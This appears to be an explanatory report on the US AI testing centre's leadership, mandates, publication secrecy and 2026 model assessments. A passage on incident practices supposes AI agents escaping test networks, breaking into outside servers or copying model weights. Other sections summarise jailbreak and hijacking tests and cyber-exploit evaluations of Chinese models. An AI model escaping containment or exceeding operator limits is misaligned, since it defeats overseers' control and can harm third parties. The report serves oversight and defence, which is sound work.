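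Fall ran only the Center, and he could ask the NIST director for staff or money or object to a decision. Raman ran both the Center and the rest of NIST, including its Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme. If the laboratory and the Center wanted the same experts, he would have to settle the matter while also heading the Center.

The arrangement gave the Center some added rank, since its head was now an Under Secretary of Commerce. The executive order of 2 June also has other agencies consult the department about frontier models through the NIST director, a role Fall did not have under the order.

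Raman presumably left much of the daily management to others. The Center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, had introduced its work to NIST's advisory committee in March. Austin Mayron had also been acting director, before Burns, and the agenda for the committee's February meeting lists him under that title (NIST, 2026). Unlike Raman, who answered directly to the department's leaders, Mayron worked under NIST's acting head.

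The department does not appear to have published a separate mandate setting out what Raman could decide and which tasks came first. The Center's web page names no director. An internal document may exist, but the public terms of the job have to be drawn from Lutnick's 2025 list of functions, the AI Action Plan and the June order.

The department gave no end date for Raman's service beyond promising a new director within weeks. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall came to the Center from a job as senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. He was therefore already available when the department lost Burns, which makes its claim that he, too, was a temporary choice slightly more credible.

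### Does the Vacancies Act limit his time?

Many acting officials in the US government serve under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998. Congress passed it after senators complained that administrations were using temporary appointments to get around the Senate, keeping people in posts "for just simply too long a period of time", as Senator Carl Levin said at the time. By default, the "first assistant" to a vacant office becomes its acting holder, but the President may instead choose a Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the agency. If the President nominates nobody, the acting official may serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that monitors compliance with the Act.

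Under section 3345 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Act's limit applies only to executive agency officers whom the President must appoint with the Senate's consent. Raman's post as NIST director is one of these offices, but the Center's directorship almost certainly isn't, because the Commerce Secretary has filled it without a Senate vote. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, chose the rest of the institute's leadership the same way in 2024, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST.

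Mayron's case also suggests that the department did not think the Act applied. Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after a presidential inauguration, when the Act allows 300 days instead of 210. Even that longer period would have ended by late December 2025. NIST still listed Mayron as acting director in February 2026, and there was no nomination to extend his time. The other explanation, that the department openly broke the law in front of its own advisory committee, is much less likely.

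The form of Raman's appointment also fits this reading. He was Fall's superior, not his first assistant, so under the Act the President would have had to direct him to serve. The department's statement mentions no presidential decision.

If the Act did apply, the 210 days would end on 14 February 2027. GAO counts the day of the vacancy as the first day. *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2024), a GAO decision about the State Department's legal adviser, counts 300 days from 20 January 2021 to 15 November. The same method, starting on 20 July 2026, gives 12 days in July, 153 from August to December, 31 in January and 14 in February.

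That date is a Sunday. When the last day falls on a day the Senate is not in session, the Act extends the period to the second day on which the Senate is next in session and receiving nominations, so Raman would probably have had slightly longer. The department did not give Fall's last day at work. If Fall stayed on after 20 July, the limit would be later by the same number of days. In early December 2026 Raman was well within the limit on any of these counts.

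Breaking the limit would have had little effect. The Act cancels an acting official's decisions only when a statute or regulation requires the holder of that office, and nobody else, to make them. GAO found that the State Department's acting legal adviser had served unlawfully since August 2023, but the department reported that his post had no such duties, so GAO had no basis to treat any of his actions as void. Congress has not defined the duties of the Center's director. People usually enforce the Act by suing over a government action that has harmed them, and the Center issues no licences or orders that would give many people a reason to sue.

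Some courts, including a federal appeals court in 2025, have struck down attempts to avoid the Act by delegating all of a vacant office's work to one person. Those rulings concern Senate-confirmed offices, so they do not clearly apply to Raman's arrangement either.

The Vacancies Act therefore does not stop Raman from serving indefinitely, but there was political pressure to replace him. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the delay in finding a permanent director was "dangerous" and asked how the department would manage without one. He also referred to a director being "nominated", which suggests a Senate process that this post does not have.

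On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills, some of which would authorise and fund a centre for AI security and innovation, according to a summary by the tracking service Govly (2026). The Vacancies Act would cover the directorship only if such a law also required the Senate to confirm the director.

### The seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan

NIST describes the Center's seventeen "taskings" under the plan only in general terms. AGORA's archive copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also names the Center in seventeen recommended actions, if one that appears in two chapters is counted twice. The table groups these actions by kind.

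| Kind of task | What the plan recommends | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| National security testing (4) | Test frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The Center leads |
| | Test adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | The Center leads |
| | Build and maintain national security tests (listed twice) | The Center, security agencies and research institutions |
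| Foreign AI (2) | Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | The Center leads |
| | Gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Five bodies, including the Center |
| Evaluation methods (2) | Publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations | NIST, including the Center |
| | Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | The Center convenes them |
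| Security research (3) | Fund research on understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA leads |
| | Organise a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | Several agencies and universities |
| | Help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Several agencies |
| Standards (2) | Write standards for high-security AI data centres | Several agencies |
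| | Write an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence leads |
| Incident response (3) | Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security leads |
| | Add AI to standards and practices for incident response | NIST, including the Center |
| | Have federal security officers consult the Center, among others, during incidents | No lead named |
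| Recruitment (1) | Hire leading AI researchers | Several agencies |

The Center leads or convenes only a few of these tasks. Most of the others depend on larger agencies. Raman could offer those agencies staff and advice but could not make them start work. The Center's role was strongest in testing, where the plan put it in charge of evaluating American and foreign models.

The plan is also less binding than the word "taskings" suggests. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* calls the plan's items "recommended policy actions". The plan sets no budget for the Center's tasks, and no timetable except for the twice-yearly meetings. Raman therefore had a good deal of freedom to decide which tasks to do first.

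In his letter, Khanna complained that the Center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject the plan explicitly gave it. But the plan asks the Center to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. Khanna's complaint is fair as a criticism of the Center's priorities, since the public learns nothing from tests that stay private, but it is weaker as a charge that the Center disobeyed the plan.

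Recruitment may have been the hardest task. In December 2025 NIST said that the Center was expanding to deliver the seventeen tasks through federal hiring, guest researchers and non-profit organisations, according to Executive Gov. But the careers page that NIST updated in September 2026 listed no open jobs, though it still called the tasks "as important as ever".

Because Raman kept his NIST post, he was also responsible for tasks the plan gave to the wider agency. These included convening NIST's AI consortium, developing national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare and agriculture, and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

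### What the June executive order gives to whom

The order of 2 June does not name the Center. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions the Commerce Department's role once, in the section on frontier models. That section requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director of NIST, a position Raman held independently of his acting appointment at the Center.

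Three agencies are in charge of that section: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), acting for the Secretary of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security. The President gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to jointly develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, including the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same deadline for jointly designing the voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next.

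The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes, and it consults NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director in this work. CISA issues binding instructions for protecting civilian government systems. It also helps organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

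The NSA director makes the most important decision, which is which models count as covered. The order lists officials the director should consult, including the head of CISA and two White House officials, but nobody from Commerce. Senator Budd (2026) read the passage differently, writing in his June letter that the order let the NSA director decide when to share test results with developers. The wording is loose enough to allow this, since the sentence on the director's "determination" follows a clause about sharing. But the decision about covered models is the more natural meaning, because the order refers to determining a threshold just before, and the listed officials would be useful in judging a model's capabilities.

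The order is in tension with the Action Plan, which had put the Center in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, specifically including cyber risks. Less than a year later, the President gave the official measurement of cyber capabilities to three other agencies. One can reconcile the two documents in principle, because the new process is classified and Lutnick's 2025 statement put the Center in charge of unclassified evaluations. In practice, a developer with a new model could get requests for early access from both the Center and the other agencies, and would probably care most about the agency whose tests decide the model's status.

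Still, the order left some of the Center's work in place. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not affect tests for biological and chemical risks or comparisons of American and Chinese models. It does not cancel the Center's agreements with developers. It also allows the agencies in charge to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could use the Center's staff and test methods.

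The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order provided no new money and left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. The Center had years of experience with such work, so it could have been an obvious choice. Budd asked the White House to let NSA and the Center work together and to allow publication where possible. But the agencies in charge would have to invite the Center to take part.

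A second presidential document overlapped with the Center's tasks. On 5 June the President issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the heads of the Defense and Energy departments, national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Action Plan had given the Center a role in both, but the Service lists no Commerce official for this work.

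Raman became acting director twelve days before the order's 1 August deadline. By then the agencies in charge had presumably made many of their choices. Fall had run the Center for most of the drafting period, but only the NIST director, who was Burkhardt until the end of June, had the formal right to be consulted.

### What Raman has said about priorities

Raman does not appear to have set out priorities for the Center in any speech, testimony or advisory committee meeting since July. An acting director who expects to leave soon has reason not to commit a successor to a programme, so this would have been understandable for a few weeks. It became less satisfactory the longer he stayed, because the June order had raised questions about the Center's work that he was well placed to answer.

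On 4 August Raman's agency, NIST, made its main AI announcement of the summer. It joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, and assigned two of its efforts to NIST's centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). These centres are separate from the Center that Raman was running.

The advisory committee meeting closest to Raman's appointment took place before it. The agenda in NIST's *June 16* (2026) lists him as the new director, two weeks before he took the oath. At the same meeting, Evans and Leaman presented NIST-wide strategic priorities in *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (2026), including faster innovation in emerging technologies, American leadership in standards, and wider commercial use of American inventions. Model testing could serve any of these priorities, but they give little indication of how much testing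 Raman wanted the Center to do.

The best evidence of Raman's views is still what he told the Senate before his confirmation, when he backed American leadership in standards and continued model testing. According to Clare Zhang, he also pledged at his hearing to deliver on the AI Action Plan. That pledge implied at the time that the Center would have a leading role in testing models for cyber risks. Raman has not publicly explained how he would keep the pledge now that the Treasury, NSA and CISA are responsible for the government's cyber benchmarks.

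## July to December 2026: testing and publications under Raman

By the time Raman became acting director, the Center had reportedly been under orders for weeks to keep its test results private. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Budd, a Republican, cited the Wall Street Journal's 9 June article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. He referred to reports that the Center had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, but did not name the person who gave the order. He sent copies to Lutnick, the White House chief of staff and the heads of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the NSA, so he probably doubted that the Commerce Department could settle the matter alone.

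In August a Democrat, Ro Khanna, also asked about the halt in his letter to Lutnick. The Associated Press article carried by ABC News also dates Congress's questions to August, and describes them as concerning reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have publicly answered the two letters. When the Associated Press asked about the Center in November, the White House sent a statement about its wider AI plans but did not answer the specific questions.

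### Arguments for publishing and for secrecy

Budd mainly argued that open results help everyone who works on AI testing, because other researchers can build on them. They also help businesses avoid insecure products. His example was the 2025 report in which CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

Independent results also help check developers' own figures, which tend to be flattering. Without independent results, a company choosing a model has little besides those figures to rely on.

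In the Associated Press article, Garance Burke compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. The comparison works well for a model's failures, such as leaking data or obeying a hijacker, but less well for offensive abilities, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help a hacker, while crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

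The administration does not appear to have published its reasons for the halt, but it is easy to argue for secrecy. Attackers can use a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to use. An adversary who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. Developers may also be less willing to hand over unreleased models if a bad result could become public, and the Center cannot compel them. Budd accepted part of this argument, writing that the government could not ignore the theft of American technology by adversaries, or attacks that use malicious prompts and poisoned training data.

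These reasons support withholding details more than withholding everything. The Center can publish a score and keep the questions private, as it does with several of its tests. Secrecy also protects very little when the model is open-weight, because attackers can download it and test it themselves.

By September, the complaint about secrecy had extended to the government's framework for evaluating frontier models. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, criticised the framework and wrote that almost nobody knew what was in it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested it under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government produced 132 pages, which by Marcus's account revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was probably the one that the June executive order had asked the Treasury, NSA and CISA to design, so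 this dispute is separate from the one about the Center's own results.

### What appeared before and after 20 July

The following record for May to November 2026 comes from NIST's list of the Center's announcements and the dates on individual documents.

| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Relative to Raman's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Before |
| 17 July | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July | Before |
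| 23 July | Joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, updated on 12 August | After |
| Between about 28 August and 16 October | Page on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | After |
| 16 October | Incident practices, written with NSA and CISA | After |
| 28 October | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from the company Scale, made in partnership with the Center | After |
| 24 November | Draft on evaluating uplift | After |

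The dates for GLM-5.3 are an estimate. On NIST's list, the GLM-5.3 page comes after the Kimi K3 page and before the incident practices. The page also mentions the release of the model's weights, which Z.ai had planned for two weeks after 14 August.

NIST attributes this work to the Center, and no source credits Raman personally with any of it. He became acting director too late to shape the GLM-5.2 assessment in that role, though he was already NIST director when the Center finished it.

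Other parts of NIST also published work on AI in these months. On 27 July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Kelley presents it as a NIST project, not the Center's.

NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Program announced two more documents in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to the terminology of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by 18 December. Raman was responsible for both as head of the agency, but neither shows whether the Center was free to publish.

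### The baseline: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how the Center worked before the reported halt. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Staff committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so their answers were unlikely to have leaked into any model's training data.

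To combine the results, the Center used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task has an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a one-half probability of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The Center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Unlike a simple average, this method accounts for the difficulty of the tasks, so the Center can compare models that took different sets of tests.

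DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, the formula would give GPT-5.5 a chance of about 93%.

The Center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

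The model did better on price, costing less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the Center could compare them. Depending on the benchmark, it was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) published its findings on 17 July, nine days after completing the assessment and more than five weeks after the Journal's article.

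For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model and ran it on the Center's own cloud servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. In the capability tests, they ran the American models without system-level safeguards, the filters that companies place around a model, but kept the refusals that developers train into the models.

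The main scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for known flaws) | not given | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software tools) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
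| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test was too easy to separate these models, and the gaps in science were small. The American lead was much larger in exploit writing and on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the Center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2's score there was within the margin of error of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

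Overall, the Center judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In cyber operations, it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the gap was about four months. In the Center's spring evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had been eight months behind overall. Chinese open-weight models may have been catching up, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

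The Center also tested GLM-5.2's security against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When the Center's automated search developed new attacks, the model appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it never refused during ten long exploit-writing tasks. People who defend software also write exploits as part of their ordinary work, so the model seems to have responded more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work itself. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though that test did not check whether the answers were correct.

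Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove its refusals, so even good safeguards offer limited protection. CAISI therefore treated the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Kimi K3, with the British institute

The Center's next report, written jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was on Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model whose release had revived the debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates the release to 16 July, a day earlier than some news reports do. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, three days after Raman's appointment and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

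Working this quickly limited what the evaluators could test. They said they ran only some cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model gets a vulnerable copy and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

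GLM-5.2's score here is higher than the 21.4% in the Center's report a week earlier. Neither report explains the difference, which could come from the set-up or from a different number of attempts. Gaps of two or three points therefore don't mean much.

The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models had done so in six and seven.

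UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation used in the test, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route for the attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the simulated attack.

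The two findings make the report more useful than a simple ranking. It showed officials worried about Chinese competition that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. People who run small networks could also learn from it that Kimi K3, which might soon be used against them, had already completed the attack once.

### GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. The delay was unusual for an open-weight developer and gave only temporary protection, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

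Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model improved on GLM-5.2 by 50% in an in-house coding test and more than doubled its results on exploitation benchmarks. The company attributes all of the improvement to further training of the same base model. The model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected.

Based on the Center's earlier results, the second claim, twice GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, would mean a score of about 43%. That is slightly above the Center's figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but well below its figure for Mythos Preview, and it would have cut the four-month gap in cyber ability considerably. But these are the developer's own figures, and the Center had found that DeepSeek's own figures overstated its progress by about six months.

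### Practices for incidents in training and evaluation

In October the Center published voluntary guidance for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator has set. For example, it would be a control incident if a developer asked an agent to solve a hacking exercise inside a test network, and the agent found a way out and broke into another company's server. If the agent did the same because an outsider had planted instructions in a file, the three agencies would treat it as an instructed action, and so not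 primarily as a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

Ordinary cybersecurity rules do not fully cover such events, because they are written for cases where a computer system is the target. In these events, the AI system causes the harm, which need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery.

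There are ten practices, in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works and is secure.
- **Respond:** preserve and analyse evidence, and stop the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

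In their technical advice, NIST, NSA and CISA assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the systems around them. An agent should therefore have access only to what its task requires. Where possible, it should run on infrastructure that the developer uses once and discards, and reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. The agencies give special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision.

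Some of the advice concerns the developer's staff more than the agent. Developers should agree in advance on how to score the severity of an incident, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. They should also write clear instructions on what an agent may do. Such instructions take little effort to write, but they only help if the agent follows them, so the technical limits matter more.

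NSA (2026) announced the document as joint work by the Center, CISA and NSA's AI security centre. NSA and the Center were therefore working together, as Budd had asked, at least on guidance. The joint document does not show whether the Center also contributed to the classified benchmarks under the June executive order.

### DualChem and the draft on uplift

On 28 October Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a tool to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Working with a company is a sensible way for a small Center to get more tests than its own staff could write.

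Benchmarks like DualChem test the model alone. A model can answer chemistry questions well and still be of little help to a beginner, who may ask the wrong questions, miss an error in the answer or lack the practical skill to use it. The Center's draft of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026), is about measuring the help that people get. NIST invites comments until 22 February 2027, and the recommendations may change because this is the initial public version.

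It follows the Center's earlier draft on testing models alone, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

An uplift study usually works like a medical trial. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and ordinary resources, such as internet search, but only one group may use the AI model. Graders who don't know which group a person belongs to then score the work. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups' scores is probably due to the model and not to the participants' skill or motivation.

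Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Two hundred beginners try to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. In the group without AI, 20 of 100 people succeed, and in the group with AI, 32 of 100 do. The uplift is

32% − 20% = 12 percentage points.

Put another way, people with AI were 1.6 times as likely to succeed. But some of the difference could be luck. The standard error of the difference is

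√(0.32 × 0.68 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 0 to 24 points. The study is compatible with no uplift at all and also with twice the uplift it measured. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 18 points, but the study would need four times as many participants.

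A developer could run a small study, find no statistically significant uplift and call the model safe. In the example, though, the interval would include an uplift of 20 points.

Another common problem is that some people in the comparison group, who are supposed to work without AI, will use a chatbot anyway. If 25 of the 100 people in that group did so and benefited as much as the people given AI, the group's expected success rate would rise from 20% to 23%, and the measured uplift would fall from 12 points to 9. Supervision can prevent this, but it makes the setting less natural.

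Researchers also have to decide what to compare the new model with. Comparing it with internet search alone measures everything that AI adds, while comparing it with last year's model measures only what the new one adds, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release. Either way, the results become outdated quickly, because a study with hundreds of people can take months. By the time it ends, the developer may have released a better model, and later users may be better at using it.

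### Did the Center stop publishing?

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in an article on ABC News that the Center "has stopped publishing its research". As a general statement, this was wrong. Since the Journal's report in June, the Center had published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a page on GLM-5.3 and, about three weeks before the article, the joint incident practices. The uplift draft came out sixteen days after the article.

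The article's narrower wording further down, about reports on "certain AI systems", fits the record better. All the 2026 model assessments on NIST's list are of Chinese models. An order covering only American models would explain why these assessments kept appearing while members of Congress complained about a halt.

The pattern is older than the order, however, which is a problem for this explanation. The Center's 2025 reports were also about Chinese models: DeepSeek's and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated that November. The joint pre-deployment test with the British that appears on NIST's list dates from when the Center was still the AI Safety Institute. The list leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking, so it could also be missing a report on an American model. But if the Center had already given up separate reports on American models, a June order to stop them would have changed little that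 outsiders could see. The Center had kept most of its evaluations private before June as well.

The order also did not stop publication of all results for American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment names Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview and gives their scores, including for writing exploits, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. The Kimi K3 text, published a week later, does not name the American models it uses for comparison. Officials may have tightened the rules in between, but the Kimi K3 text is weak evidence of that because it is a short preliminary report written with another government.

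The evidence is also mixed when the reports are sorted by subject. The Center continued to publish cyber results for Chinese models, so these cannot have been off limits in general. Censorship findings are more likely to have been. The 2025 report on DeepSeek covered censorship, but the assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not, which supports Khanna's complaint that the Center had stopped publishing such findings. However, the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation came out on 1 May, more than a month before the Journal's article, so the Center may have dropped the subject for other reasons, such as a lack of staff.

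The halt could also have been temporary. NIST's list shows no model assessment between 1 May and 17 July, then two within a week. Officials may have lifted the order in July or begun to approve reports one at a time. Budd's letter arrived during the gap, but there is no evidence that it led to the later assessments.

A restriction on separate reports about American frontier models seems the most likely explanation, perhaps with case-by-case approval of other reports. Such a restriction would fit the administration's interests, since reports on Chinese models mostly show American companies ahead, while a critical report on an American model could embarrass a company whose cooperation the Center needs. It would also leave a large gap in public knowledge, because the most capable models of 2026 were American.

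## September to December 2026: White House supervision and the search for a permanent director

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for ordering the Center to hold back its results, and by the autumn of 2026 it was no longer clear who supervised the Center. Officially, Raman did, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but unnamed officials told reporters that the White House had a growing role in supervising it.

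### Lutnick's invitation

The earliest sign of this dates from the spring but became public only on 12 October, when The Information reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the Center jointly. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the source was a senior Commerce Department official, who said Lutnick had made the invitation six months earlier.

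That puts the invitation around mid-April, close to the week the department hired and lost Collin Burns. If Lutnick invited the two men before Burns started work on 20 April, it is strange that some senior White House figures reportedly weren't briefed on his selection. It would make more sense if Lutnick invited them just after Burns's removal, to avoid another surprise, but "six months" is too rough to show which came first.

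It is also unclear whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted. Senator Budd addressed his June letter about unpublished results to them and only copied Lutnick, which is consistent with their having accepted. But Cairncross and Chris Fall were holding separate technical meetings that month, which doesn't look much like joint management.

Cairncross's office was in poor shape to take on a second organisation. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) cited multiple unnamed people who said morale there had fallen significantly, partly because of misgivings in government and industry about its handling of AI and cybersecurity. Some staff were thinking of leaving, and the head of policy and a deputy policy official, Alexandra Seymour, had recently left.

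### The new name and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term was meant to reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunity", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Agencies were also not to acknowledge the old term, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

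NIST last edited its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following afternoon. The page now has the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

The Center's new name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, put innovation before standards and kept almost the same acronym. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name did not change the Center's functions or its place in NIST.

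The list of functions on the Center's page, which NIST revised to use the new term, is useful evidence about supervision. It includes Kratsios's office, OSTP, among the bodies with which the Center coordinates on evaluations, along with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It does not mention Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

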